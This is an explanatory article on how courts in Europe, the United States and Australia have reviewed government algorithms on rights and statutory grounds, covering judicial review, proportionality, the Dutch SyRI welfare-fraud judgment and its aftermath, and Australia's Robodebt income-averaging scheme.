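# Court rulings against government algorithms on rights grounds

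## How courts come to judge government algorithms

Automated decision systems are software that makes or strongly shapes an official decision about a person. Governments use them to calculate benefits, issue debt notices, pick out suspected fraudsters, grade visa applications and screen grants. Since the mid-2010s, courts in Europe and the United States have stopped or restricted some of these systems, and governments there and in Australia have given up others under pressure from lawsuits. Few countries had laws written for such software when the cases began, so claimants relied on older law: constitutional guarantees, human rights treaties, data protection rules, and the general principle that officials may do only what the law allows. For *Retrofitters, pragmatists and activists*, Fraser and Stardust (2025) interviewed twenty Australian litigators, advocates and scholars, one of whom called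 this use of older law "retrofitting".

Challenges to government algorithms usually reach court through judicial review, in which a court examines whether a law or official act is lawful, not whether it is wise.

### Four kinds of system

The simplest systems are calculators that apply rules a person wrote. The same inputs always give the same result, and anyone who has the rules can repeat the arithmetic by hand. Australia's Robodebt scheme was one such system. It spread a person's annual income evenly over the fortnights of the year and raised welfare debts from the averages. If a rule is wrong, the error recurs in every case where the authority applies it.

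Data matching links records from different authorities to find discrepancies or select people for checks. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the judgment on the Dutch welfare fraud system SyRI, describes an early example. In a project called Waterproof, launched in 2005, Dutch authorities compared water consumption with the recorded living situation of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities. Water use that does not fit the registered household may mean that someone lives elsewhere, but it may also mean a leaking pipe, so it matters a good deal who checks the mismatch before the authority acts on it.

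A trained risk score is a number or flag that estimates how likely a person is to have committed fraud, to offend or to be ineligible. Developers derive it statistically from past cases. American criminal courts have used a product called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In a self-learning system, the decision criteria change through training on data, without a person writing them. Even the system's developers may be unable to say which facts about a person produced a given score.

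The newest algorithms that governments use are general-purpose language models, which are not built for a particular official task. An official types an instruction in ordinary language and the model returns text. US officials, for example, used ChatGPT to screen humanities grants that the government then cancelled. The criteria come partly from the instruction and partly from the model's training, and the model can answer the same question differently on different days.

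Many real systems are mixtures. Robodebt took its income figures from tax records, and SyRI applied a risk score to matched files.

### What a court reviews

A claimant may challenge the law that authorises a system, a decision about one person, or the practice of the authority that uses it, but courts seldom judge the code itself. *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State* (Sales, 2024), a lecture by a justice of the UK Supreme Court, explains why in England. The court asks whether the procedure was fair, whether the authority stayed within its powers, whether the decision fell within the range of reasonable responses and, in some cases, whether it was proportionate. It does not consider the merits of the decision. It ordinarily hears no oral evidence, receives little expert evidence and makes no general order to hand over documents. Instead, it relies on the authority's "duty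 of candour", its obligation to explain the relevant facts fully, including those that hurt its case.

Austrian administrative courts examine individual cases more closely. They must make their own legal assessment of each case whether or not the authority used an algorithm, according to *Case 2 Unjustified Denial of a Licence* (2026), part of a comparative study in the *Italian Journal of Public Law*. Their access to the software is also limited. If the source code is not in the case file, the court can ask the authority for it, but the authority may not hand it over where official secrecy applies.

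A government can lose without anyone showing that its software is inaccurate. In the SyRI case, the government kept its risk model secret, so the Hague District Court could not check the government's description of it and ruled on the safeguards in the legislation. A court may also leave a bad system in place because a statute permits it and the claimant cannot prove the errors. A government that loses may be able to keep running much the same program after passing a better statute or sending better letters.

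Winning a challenge to one decision may do little for other people with the same complaint, and challenging a whole policy is harder. Sales cites a 2021 ruling in which the UK Supreme Court asked whether a policy could be operated lawfully, or whether it was clear from the outset that a material and identifiable number of cases would go wrong. The court declined to assess statistically whether the risk of unfairness was acceptable. This makes risk scores harder to challenge, because their errors are statistical by nature.

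Almost everyone Fraser and Stardust interviewed saw some role for lawsuits. Terry Carney, for many years a member of Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal, was among the more pessimistic, because courts may review only whether a government decision was legal. He suggested developing better means of merits review, which covers whether a decision was the right one and so allows a much wider range of complaints.

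### Five families of argument

The most basic objection is that the authority acted ultra vires, meaning without the legal power to do what it did. The court reads the statute to decide whether it allows this body to take this step in this way. Legislators have often named a minister or an official as the person who decides, and Sales warns that a power to delegate to a human subordinate may not extend to delegating to a machine. A related rule against "fettering" a discretion bars an official whom a statute requires to judge each case from blindly following a formula. The government therefore has to identify a legal power that covers the decision and, if the statute requires judgment, a person who exercised it. Sales suggests that the official must have exercised real oversight, with the authority and competence to change the result, and must have considered all the relevant data. It can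 even be unclear whether an automated output counts as a decision at all. Fraser and Stardust think *Pintarich*, a 2018 Australian case about automated communications from the tax office, left that question more confused than before.

Complaints about notice are most prominent in the United States, where the constitutional right to procedural due process entitles people to notice and a fair chance to contest the state's decision before it takes away their life, liberty or property. Courts ask whether people learned what the authority was doing, and why, in a form they could respond to. The Regulatory Review's *What Do U.S. Courts Say About the Use of AI?* (2024) derives six minimum requirements from procedural violations found by American courts. The first is a notice with understandable reasons, enough detail for the recipient to spot an error, and proper information about the data and the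 algorithm. In some settings, English law imposes a similar duty to tell people the gist of the case against them.

Giving a reason may not be enough. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) gives the example of a person who learns that her risk score was 0.73. She has a partial explanation, but she cannot verify the score, try other inputs or produce evidence against it. To answer such a complaint, a government must show that it gave reasons and that there was a workable way to dispute them.

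In a discrimination claim, the court asks whether the system treats people worse because of a protected characteristic such as ethnicity or sex, or leaves a protected group worse off without sufficient justification. The system's outputs can matter more than its code. Stewart describes a case against a private employer, iTutorGroup, in which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission relied on the pattern of rejections among older applicants, which one refused applicant would not have seen, and obtained a $365,000 settlement. A government has to show that the difference does not exist or that it has an adequate justification, which is hard to do if it never checked for one. Sales argues that the English duty to make reasonable inquiries before deciding could include examining a system for the risk of bias.

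Other claimants first ask for the source code, the criteria, the data or an explanation. If the government refuses, it must justify the refusal, and the court decides whether the claimant has a legal right to the information and whether an exception applies, such as official secrecy, trade secrets or the privacy of third parties. *Case 6 Biased Fraud Detection Algorithm* (2026) explains that in Austria an administrative court can find that an authority wrongly refused a request, and the authority must then provide the information. A claimant who wins such a case gets the information, but the benefit cut or debt stands until someone uses that information to challenge it.

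Disclosure also has limits. Sales distinguishes systems that are kept secret, systems that only people who read code can understand, and systems too complex for anyone to follow. A court order can end the secrecy and an expert can read the code, but neither helps much with a process that nobody understands. When an authority cannot explain its own system, Sales suggests that courts may have to presume the decision unlawful and send it back to a human official.

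Stewart collected 168 legal disputes over public and private algorithms from 2012 to 2025. Challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 resolved cases in which they had at least partial access to evidence about the system, and in one of the 11 in which they had no access. This gap probably exaggerates how much access matters. Stewart coded the cases alone, counted settlements of $50,000 or more as successes, and warns of strong selection effects. In borderline cases, challengers who could make specific, testable claims were also counted as having partial access, and people with specific claims tend to have better cases anyway.

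The remaining claims concern privacy. In Europe they rest mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life, and in Germany on informational self-determination, the constitutional right to decide how one's personal data is disclosed and used. A government may interfere with either right if the interference passes the proportionality test.

### The proportionality test

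Proportionality requires that an interference with a right have a legal basis and a legitimate aim, and go no further than that aim justifies. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2024) sets out the order in which the court asks its questions. Suppose a benefits office wants to find fraud by linking the bank, energy and housing records of everyone who receives a housing allowance. The court first asks whether the complaint concerns private life, family life, home or correspondence, and whether the state has interfered with it. Linking personal records on this scale would be an interference.

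The court next asks whether the interference is "in accordance with the law". Under the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, this means that the interference must have a basis in domestic law, not just in practice, and that people must be able to find that law and foresee its effects. If the benefits office has started linking files without a legal basis, it loses at this stage. Reed (2026), the President of the UK Supreme Court, stresses in the lecture *What judges talk about when they talk about proportionality* that the later questions arise only once the measure has passed this test.

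The aim must then be one that Article 8 lists, such as public safety, the prevention of crime or the economic well-being of the country, and preventing benefit fraud easily qualifies.

What remains is whether the interference is "necessary in a democratic society", and most of the argument takes place here. The European court balances the interests rather freely. British judges follow a four-part scheme, of Canadian origin, which the UK Supreme Court adopted in 2013 in a case about sanctions on an Iranian bank. As Reed sets it out, the court asks:

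1. whether the objective is important enough to justify limiting a right;
2. whether the measure has a rational connection to the objective;
3. whether a less intrusive measure would have done, without unacceptably compromising the objective;
4. whether the harm to the people affected outweighs the importance of the objective, to the extent that the measure will actually contribute to it.

For the benefits office, the first two questions are probably easy, because fraud costs public money and undeclared savings do show up in bank records. The third is harder, because the office could perhaps check only claims that already contain a contradiction, or do without the energy data. The fourth is whether the fraud the system would find, which may be much less than all the fraud there is, justifies searching the records of many honest recipients. Reed, following the Canadian judge Beverley McLachlin,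 considers this last question essential because the other three start from the purpose of the measure, and only the fourth gives full weight to its effects on people.

Written safeguards matter a good deal in this balance. In *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom*, a 2008 case about stored fingerprints and DNA profiles, the European court called for clear rules on matters such as how the data is stored and used, when third parties can access it, and how it is destroyed. The Hague District Court later drew on this case.

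Judges still may not substitute their own policy for the government's. The European court allows states some discretion, called the "margin of appreciation", which is wide for economic policy and national security and narrow for restrictions on political debate. According to Reed, it also gives more discretion to a state whose parliament considered the intrusion carefully. A general rule can be proportionate even if it produces some hard cases.

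### Who may sue, and what a court can order

The obvious claimant is the person whose benefit the authority stopped or whose application it refused. In English law, a claimant needs a "sufficient interest" in the matter, which courts read broadly, according to Chambers' *Public and Administrative Law 2025* (2025), a guide for practitioners. Secrecy can prevent such claims, because people who do not know that a system has processed their data cannot show that it has. In the SyRI case, for example, the Hague District Court turned away two writers who could not show a concrete connection between their lives and the system, but heard the claims of four civil society organisations, which Dutch law allows to sue on behalf of a wider group.

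A class action, in which a few named people sue for everyone in the same position, suits cases where software makes the same mistake thousands of times. Legal costs are still an obstacle, and Fraser and Stardust note that a losing party in Australia may have to pay the other side's costs as well as its own. Deadlines are another obstacle. English claimants must normally apply promptly, and within three months at most, which Sales thinks may be too short to build a case against an opaque system.

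If the claim succeeds, the court chooses a remedy. *The Administrative Court Judicial Review Guide 2025* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2025) lists the remedies available in England and Wales. A quashing order sets a decision aside, and the authority usually has to decide again. A mandatory order requires the authority to do something, a prohibiting order forbids it from doing something, and an injunction can do either. Damages compensate for loss. A declaration only states the legal position, though governments often act on it.

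Courts differ most in what they can do to legislation. British judges can declare an Act of Parliament incompatible with the Convention, but the Act stays in force until Parliament changes it. Dutch judges must refuse to apply a statute that conflicts with a binding treaty right, and the German Constitutional Court can annul statutes. If a court grants a stay, which suspends a ruling until the appeal is over, the ruling may have little immediate effect.

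English courts also have some discretion to withhold a remedy. Finding one automated decision unlawful may cast doubt on thousands of earlier ones. Judges have said that the prospect of chaos will not deter them from granting relief, but Sales finds it hard to name a case in which a court did so while really expecting chaos. He wants courts to give an authority time to repair a generally effective system.

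Some of the most famous cases against government algorithms were not decided on rights grounds, and a few ended before a court ruled on the algorithm. The Robodebt class action ended in a settlement that a judge approved, but Fraser and Stardust point out that it made no binding law. In 2020 the British Home Office dropped a tool for grading visa applications after a legal challenge, before any court had ruled on it. Other judgments rest on an ordinary statute, such as a benefits law or a data protection act. This is normal legal practice, and Reed describes Britain's Human Rights Act as "a failsafe, not the starting point". The difference matters because a legislature can amend a statute far more easily than a constitution, and a settlement binds only the parties to it. The accounts below note the outcome and legal basis of each case.

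## The Dutch welfare fraud system SyRI

SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie ("system risk indication"), allowed Dutch authorities to combine their records on the residents of an area and pick out people to investigate for benefit fraud, tax fraud or breaches of labour law. On 5 February 2020, The Hague District Court held that the legislation behind SyRI breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights and had no binding effect. Philip Alston, then the UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, said in a statement published by Scoop (*Landmark ruling by Dutch court stops govt spying attempts*) that this was one of the first times a court anywhere had invoked human rights to stop welfare authorities from using digital technologies.

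### From linked files to a statute

The method used in SyRI is older than the SyRI law. In 2003 a group of Dutch authorities agreed to fight benefit fraud, tax fraud and illegal employment with joint "intervention teams", under a national steering group known by its Dutch initials, LSI. After the data protection authority criticised the Waterproof project's checks on water use, government investigators moved the linking of files into a closed environment they called the "black box", where they also developed risk profiles until 2010.

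In 2011, the Ministry of Social Affairs started the project that led to the SyRI legislation, according to an inquiry hearing transcript from the Tweede Kamer (2023), the lower house of the Dutch parliament. Çapkurt and Schuurmans write in their note on the case that the legislature acted under great political pressure. From 1 January 2014, section 65 of the SUWI Act, which governs the organisation of Dutch social security, gave SyRI a legal basis. A government decree set out the details later that year.

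The Council of State, which advises the Dutch government on legislation, reviewed the decree before it took effect. It found the categories of personal data broad and advised the government to reconsider whether all were necessary. The government replied in the official gazette, the Staatscourant (2014), that the list followed sets of data that municipalities and benefit agencies were already entitled to receive.

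### How a SyRI project worked

A project began with a request from at least two authorities. Municipalities, the two national benefit agencies, the tax administration, the immigration service and the labour inspectorate could take part. Police and prosecutors could ask for a project's results but not for a project itself. The request had to state the project's aim, the data each participant would supply, and the risk model and indicators the project would use. Each participant judged whether its own data were necessary and proportionate. The LSI then advised the Minister of Social Affairs, who decided whether the project would start and announced it in the official gazette.

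The decree allowed 17 categories of data. They covered:

- work, taxes, property, pensions and debts;
- benefits and allowances, and grounds for excluding someone from them;
- housing and identity;
- education, civic integration and efforts to return to work;
- fines, permits, business activities and past compliance with the law;
- whether a person had health insurance.

The Benefits Intelligence Agency, a public body, combined the files. It replaced names, addresses and citizen service numbers with codes, and kept a separate key that linked each code to a person. Software then compared the coded records with the risk model. According to the government's explanation in court, the model gave points for each indicator it found, with more points for indicators that were less likely to occur. A record whose total exceeded a fixed threshold became a "potential hit".

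The public knew only a few examples of indicators, from the legislative history and the government's arguments in court. These included a couple claiming benefits from two addresses while living at one, a bank balance that had grown sharply within a year, and a person who rented several garages in one neighbourhood and registered several vehicles in a short time.

For each potential hit, the agency used the key to restore the person's identity and sent the data to the ministry. The agency had to destroy its remaining files within four weeks. Analysts at the labour inspectorate checked the hits for false positives and decided who was worth investigating. The minister then issued a risk report on each of those people to the authorities in the project. No authority could base a sanction on the report alone.

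Risk reports stayed in a register for up to two years. People could ask whether the register contained a report about them, but nobody had to tell them that one existed or that a project had used their data. Residents of two Rotterdam neighbourhoods received a letter in advance, though the law did not require one.

### Where it was used and what it found

Between 2008 and 2014, the intervention teams carried out 160 projects, 22 of which used SyRI or its precursors. Of the 21 that had finished, 19 examined addresses in a particular neighbourhood. After the legislation took effect, the ministry launched only five more, including projects in Rotterdam, Haarlem and Capelle aan den IJssel. The government confirmed in court that it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts.

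SyRI's results appear to have been poor. *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights* (Appelman, Ó Fathaigh and van Hoboken, 2021) cites reporting in the newspaper *de Volkskrant* that SyRI had not uncovered a single case of fraud. DutchNews.nl (2019) describes the newspaper's findings more cautiously, saying it was unclear whether SyRI had detected any fraud in four of the areas. The government later conceded that the system had not proved itself.

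### The lawsuit and the secret model

A coalition sued in March 2018, and the court heard the case of four of its members: the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, two privacy groups and an organisation representing psychotherapists and their patients. The trade union federation FNV joined the case in support of them. The court did not hear the claim of the National Client Council, which represents benefit recipients, because the council had no legal personality and so could not sue.

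Alston wrote to the court to express his concerns, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020). He objected to the choice of targets as well as the technology. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports (2024) quotes him comparing such systems to inspectors who knock on every door in one area and examine everyone's records while leaving better-off areas alone.

The parties disagreed about what SyRI was. The claimants described a dragnet that used deep learning and data mining on large groups of unsuspecting people. The government described a "simple decision tree" that compared existing facts to find discrepancies, and denied that SyRI was self-learning or predicted who would commit an offence. But it refused to disclose the risk model or the indicators, even to the court, saying that people could then adjust their behaviour.

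AlgorithmWatch found this reason unconvincing because many of the indicators, such as low water use, were already known or easy to guess. That objection is fair for the indicators but applies less to the points and the threshold, which nobody outside the government knew.

Despite the secrecy, the court did not accept the claimants' description of SyRI. It rejected the claim that the system collected data at random, because the decree listed every permitted category of data, and it assumed that SyRI did not currently use deep learning. However, the legislation did not rule out deep learning, and the ministry could revise the risk model after each project. The court therefore assessed what the legislation allowed, including techniques that the government said it was not using.

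The court also found that a risk report had a significant effect on the private life of the person concerned, although the government stressed that a report did not always lead to an investigation. The court reasoned that several authorities could use the report and that it could stay in a register for two years without the person's knowledge. It left open whether issuing a report was an automated decision of the kind that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits.

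### What the court accepted

The court accepted much of the government's case. Both sides agreed that SyRI interfered with private life and that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. The claimants denied that there was a pressing need for such an intrusive instrument and argued that SyRI had produced no results and that the authorities should check applications more strictly at the start. The court disagreed, as the government had put social security fraud at €153 million and welfare fraud at between €500 million and €1 billion, and the claimants had not contested these figures. It also held that Article 8 did not require the state to show in advance that SyRI was effective.

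The court did not object to data matching or risk profiles as such. The government cited earlier cases in which the Netherlands' highest social security court had allowed authorities to link files to select people for checks. The Hague judges considered those cases different because they involved limited data and profiles justified by objective criteria. SyRI could draw on far more data from far more sources, and the judges could not see its criteria.

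### Why the legislation failed

The legislation failed the last part of the Article 8 test, which requires the interference to be necessary in a democratic society. The court examined the legislation fully on this point, while allowing the state a certain margin of appreciation. Drawing on *S. and Marper*, it also held that the state had a special responsibility to strike the right balance when it applied new technology.

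The court judged the balance using three principles of EU data protection law. Transparency means that people can find out who is processing their data and why. Purpose limitation means that an authority collects data for a specified purpose and does not use them for anything incompatible with it. Data minimisation limits the data to what that purpose requires.

The court treated transparency as the most important of the three. The legislation gave no information about which facts could justify a finding of increased risk, what kind of algorithm the model used, or how the inspectorate had validated it. People with a risk report could therefore hardly defend themselves against it, and even people without one could not tell whether the authorities had processed their data on correct grounds. The analysts' check for false positives did not solve this, because their method was also secret.

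The court found the stated purpose of the data sharing specific enough, but objected to the amount of data that the authorities could use. The judges found it "hard to imagine any type of personal data" that SyRI could not process, which echoed the Council of State's criticism. Each authority assessed only its own files, and nobody independent checked beforehand whether combining them was proportionate. The LSI could not provide this check because its advice was not binding and its members came from bodies with an interest in finding fraud. The government had carried out a single data protection impact assessment, before the GDPR applied, and could not explain why it did not do one for each project.

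The court weighed these defects together. It required insight into the indicators and the model, "or at least" other legal safeguards to compensate for the lack of insight, but it did not demand full publication of the model. The government might therefore be able to keep part of a future system's model secret if, for example, an independent body examined each project in advance.

Appelman and colleagues welcome the emphasis on safeguards but criticise the court's reasoning. EU law requires the rights in the EU Charter to protect people at least as well as the matching Convention rights, but this does not mean that Article 8 of the Convention includes every extra protection in EU law. The court could have applied the GDPR directly. They suggest that it relied on Article 8 partly because Dutch judges may not test statutes against the Dutch constitution, which makes Article 8 a familiar basis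 for a claim. The data protection principles gave the court concrete standards for assessing SyRI without a technical analysis of the GDPR. Reading these principles into Article 8 was less bold than it looks, because the court noted that both sides' arguments assumed that the principles applied.

Appelman and colleagues also object that the court did not first decide whether the legislation was clear and foreseeable enough to be a proper legal basis. They think this omission made the secrecy look like a defect that the government could repair with better safeguards.

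### Discrimination

The claimants, with Alston's support, argued that SyRI stigmatised poor neighbourhoods. If the authorities look for fraud only in certain districts, they will find more of it there, and the districts' bad reputation will seem justified. The court said that using SyRI only in problem districts was not necessarily disproportionate. But it saw a risk that the system would make biased connections based on low socio-economic status or an immigration background, and without access to the model it could not tell whether the government had dealt with that risk.

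The court therefore did not find that SyRI discriminated, but treated the possibility of discrimination as another reason to require transparency. Appelman and colleagues find it remarkable that the court considered discrimination in a privacy case, but they warn that this approach can make a political and social problem look like a technical one. However, the approach meant that the claimants did not have to prove a pattern of unequal treatment from data they did not have.

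### What the court ordered

Reports of the ruling often overstated it. Human Rights Watch's *Dutch Ruling a Victory for Rights of the Poor* reported that the court had ordered the government to halt its use of SyRI. In Privacy First's *SyRI algorithm system banned after court ruling*, one of the claimants wrote that the government "must stop" profiling citizens in this way. A legal blog post, *Fortunately, my prognosis was wrong*, objected that the court had ruled only that the legislation had no binding effect, not that SyRI itself was unlawful.

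The text of the judgment supports the blog post. In the operative part, which sets out the court's decision, the judges ruled that section 65 of the SUWI Act and chapter 5a of the decree had no binding effect on the four successful claimants and the people they represented. One of these claimants, Privacy First, acts for all citizens of the Netherlands. The court ordered the state to pay costs of €3,250.51 and made the judgment provisionally enforceable as far as possible. It dismissed all other claims.

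The court did not assess the claimants' request for a ban on processing personal data in SyRI, because it read the request as concerning only the two writers whose claims it had turned away. It also refused to order the government to publish the risk models used in two projects, because the claimants could seek them in an administrative court. It found the request that the state destroy all data collected for SyRI too general. The court also left in force section 64 of the Act, which gave the same authorities a general power to exchange data to combat fraud.

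In practice, the ruling ended SyRI because the minister no longer had a valid legal basis for new projects. The government read the judgment the same way.

### No appeal, and more neighbourhood projects

In a letter to parliament on 23 April 2020, State Secretary Tamara van Ark announced that the government would not appeal (Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid*, 2020). One reason she gave was that SyRI had not proved its value. She wrote that the authorities could no longer use SyRI in its current form, that no projects were running, and that the ministry would not consider new requests. She wanted to develop a new instrument with better privacy safeguards, and said that risk-based checks and cooperation in the LSI should continue.

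In 2022 Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction* revealed that authorities had continued to run fraud projects through the LSI, selecting dozens of low-income neighbourhoods. The projects' indicators included being a single mother who had a baby while on welfare, and the projects also analysed data such as water use, debts and vehicles. Lighthouse Reports and the original claimants saw the projects as a slightly adapted SyRI. The projects were legally different because they did not use the instrument in section 65, but residents may have found the difference hard to notice.

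The government ordered an external review and in November 2023 halted all neighbourhood-oriented projects against benefit fraud. A letter to the Tweede Kamer that month set out new goals and core values for the LSI, which kept its role in enforcement. A year later the social affairs minister, Van Hijum, sent parliament a study of how LSI projects protected privacy and prevented discrimination (*Kamerbrief over onderzoeken uitgevoerd voor Landelijke Stuurgroep Interventieteams*, 2024).

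### The childcare benefits scandal

SyRI was separate from the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which became widely known in the same period, but people often confuse the two. The authority that paid childcare benefits falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud, relying partly on a machine learning model that illegally used dual nationality as a risk factor. According to Lighthouse Reports, the harm to more than 20,000 parents ranged from trauma to bankruptcy, and Mark Rutte's government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The government later admitted institutional racism. Prosecutors decided not to bring charges of extortion and discrimination, and the Ministerie van Financiën's *Uitspraak beklagprocedure* (2022) reports that an appeal court rejected a complaint against that decision. OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories* describes both systems as targeted and discriminatory,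 but the SyRI judgment did not cover the benefits model and found only a risk of discrimination. Lighthouse Reports later found that the benefits authority had also used the model from the scandal to flag addresses for LSI projects.

### A new law on data sharing

Soon after the SyRI judgment, the government sent parliament a bill, known as the WGS, on data sharing in partnerships between authorities. Critics called it "Super SyRI". The groups behind the lawsuit protested in a letter to the cabinet, Platform Bescherming Burgerrechten's *Behandeling wetsvoorstel Wet Gegevensverwerking Samenwerkingsverbanden* (2020). They argued that by not appealing, the government had accepted the court's core finding that SyRI lacked proper limits and effective safeguards.

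The bill did not target welfare fraud, but the version that Appelman and colleagues examined let the government add partnerships by decree, including in social welfare. They thought this was hard to reconcile with the state's special responsibility for new technology, because parliament would not debate each system in detail. They were concerned that a government could fix SyRI's lack of a valid legal basis by creating a very broad one.

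Parliament changed the bill several times. Privacy-Web's *Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* reports that the Council of State eventually found that the changes largely met its requirements, and that the Senate passed the bill on 18 June 2024. A second act, in the Staatsblad's *Wijziging van de Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* (2024), requires parliament's involvement in any decision to add partnerships. The law requires the authorities to notify people when they exchange data about them, with some exceptions. The IT magazine Computable reports that the justice minister had to assure senators that the exceptions would not become the rule. The trade union federation FNV and the National Client Council still feared new benefits scandals.

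The WGS has been in force since 1 March 2025. The Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024) explains that the law covers four existing partnerships, which deal with organised crime, illicit money flows, hidden assets, and complex cases such as domestic violence. The government has answered critics by saying that the law sets strict conditions for sharing that was already taking place. This is a reasonable answer for the four partnerships, none of which replaces SyRI, but it gives less assurance about partnerships that a later government might add.

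The SyRI provisions remained in law for years after the judgment. A bill introduced in 2025 would delete them. Aartsen, the minister responsible, confirmed in *Nota van wijziging* (2026) that the deletion would apply retroactively from 5 February 2020, the day of the judgment. A parliamentary committee debated the bill on 7 September 2026, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een wetgevingsoverleg* (2026).

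The same bill would let municipalities and benefit agencies combine data to find people who are not receiving benefits they are entitled to. The explanatory memorandum, the Tweede Kamer's *Memorie van toelichting* (2025), estimates that 35% of people entitled to general social assistance did not receive it in 2021. Data that other organisations supply for this purpose may not be used for enforcement, but the agencies may still check for fraud with records they already hold. A planning document from the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, lists a further bill to modernise the legal grounds for data processing and regulate investigative powers.

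## Australia's Robodebt scheme

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that used automated data matching to find people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare, and then demanded the money back. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019. The government eventually admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts that rested only on income averaging, the scheme's main method. By then it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. These figures come from the summary of the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the judgment on the first class action settlement.

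### How income averaging worked

Centrelink, the agency that pays Australian benefits, calculates them by the fortnight. Recipients who also work must report their earnings each fortnight, and their benefit for that fortnight falls if they earn above a certain amount. The tax office's records cover longer periods, often a whole financial year. Robodebt used income averaging to estimate fortnightly earnings from these records, as if a person had earned the same amount in every fortnight.

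The system divided a person's income in the tax records by the number of fortnights in the period, which is 26 for a full year. It then compared the average with the earnings the person had reported to Centrelink at the time. If the difference suggested an overpayment, the person received a letter asking them to confirm or update their income. If no information arrived by the deadline, the system treated the tax data as correct and raised a debt, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*.

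In a simplified example, a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the financial year and then loses her job. For the other 13 fortnights, she receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight and correctly reports no income. Her tax record shows earnings of A$26,000 for the year, which the system averages to A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, an income of A$1,000 would reduce it by A$450. The system therefore calculates that Centrelink overpaid her by A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights, creating a debt of A$5,850, although she was entitled to every dollar she received. A 10% penalty, which Centrelink added to some debts, would bring the total to A$6,435.

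The calculation would have been right if the same woman had earned A$1,000 every fortnight of the year without reporting it. Averaging works for people with steady incomes, but many people on benefits have casual, part-time or occasional work. Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved the first settlement, wrote that this should have been obvious to the ministers and senior officials in charge.

Robodebt used simple arithmetic rather than a model trained on past cases. The automation mattered because it let Centrelink raise debts in bulk without first using its power to ask employers or banks what people had actually earned. Centrelink then collected the money by reducing later benefits, seizing tax refunds, taking money from bank accounts and hiring private debt collectors.

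### Why tribunal decisions did not stop it

People who disputed a debt could ask the department for an internal review and then appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. The tribunal rejected income averaging many times. The government kept using the method despite these decisions, and also had legal advice that it was unlawful, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the judgment that approved a second settlement.

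The tribunal's role explains how this was possible. In a merits review, it remade the official's decision on the evidence before it, so a successful appeal replaced one decision about one person. The tribunal had to interpret the law, but *Evidentiary Burdens and the Recovery of Social Security Debts* (Rudge and O'Donovan, 2026) points out that a tribunal's reading of a statute does not bind the government as a court's judgment does. Centrelink could therefore cancel the debt of someone who appealed and send the same letter to thousands of others.

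The department could have appealed to the tribunal's second tier and from there to the Federal Court, which would have settled the question. It was presumably reluctant to do so because a loss in court would have cast doubt on every averaged debt, while a loss in the tribunal affected only one. Most recipients could not realistically seek a court ruling themselves. They had to find payslips from years earlier, and the tribunal generally did not publish its first-tier decisions, so they could not easily learn that others had won.

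Terry Carney, the former tribunal member who favours better merits review over lawsuits, ruled against the government on Robodebt five times. He testified that he lost his post afterwards (The New Daily, 2024). His rulings were the kind of review he recommends, and they correctly decided the cases of the people who had appealed, but the department did not have to apply the same reasoning to anyone else.

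### The Amato case

Deanna Amato, a local government worker, had received benefits while studying. Centrelink averaged her income for the 2011–12 financial year and decided that she had misreported her earnings from April to June 2012. It sent eight letters to her old address, which she had no duty to update because she no longer received benefits. When she did not reply, Centrelink raised a debt of A$2,754 against her, including a 10% penalty.

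Amato first heard of the debt in January 2019, when she learned that Centrelink had taken her entire tax refund of A$1,709.87. Victoria Legal Aid, which represented her, describes what followed in its *Explainer* (2019). After she filed her case in the Federal Court, Centrelink used its powers to ask her former employer and her bank for the actual figures. It then calculated that it had overpaid her by A$1.48 and cancelled the rest of the debt. Victoria Legal Aid's *'I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice'* (2019) records that Centrelink also refunded the money before the case ended.

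Her lawyers argued that the Social Security Act based benefits on actual fortnightly income, so an annual average could not establish a debt. They also argued that Centrelink could not make people disprove a debt it had never properly established. They said the Act allowed a penalty only if Centrelink was satisfied that a person had knowingly given misleading information or had failed to provide information as the law required. They also said the Act did not allow Centrelink to seize a refund for a debt that did not exist.

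The lawyers filed these arguments on 11 November 2019. Eight days later, the media reported that the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, would stop raising debts based on averaging alone. On 25 November the government wrote to the court and conceded that the averaged debt, the penalty and the seizure were unlawful. Justice Davies made orders with both sides' consent on 27 November. The government agreed to pay Amato A$92 in interest and had to pay her legal costs.

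### A question of statutory power

The orders, quoted in Information Age (2019), stated that the official had no material that could support the conclusion that a debt had arisen, and that the conclusion was therefore "irrational, in the requisite legal sense". A decision is irrational in this sense if the evidence cannot support the finding that the statute requires, however sensible the policy may have seemed.

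Under the Social Security Act, an overpayment is a debt to the government only if a provision of the Act expressly makes it one. The main provision applies when a person received a payment they were not entitled to. Entitlement depends on income in particular fortnights, which neither an annual total nor a failure to reply to a letter establishes. Officials who demanded repayment without other evidence were acting beyond their legal powers.

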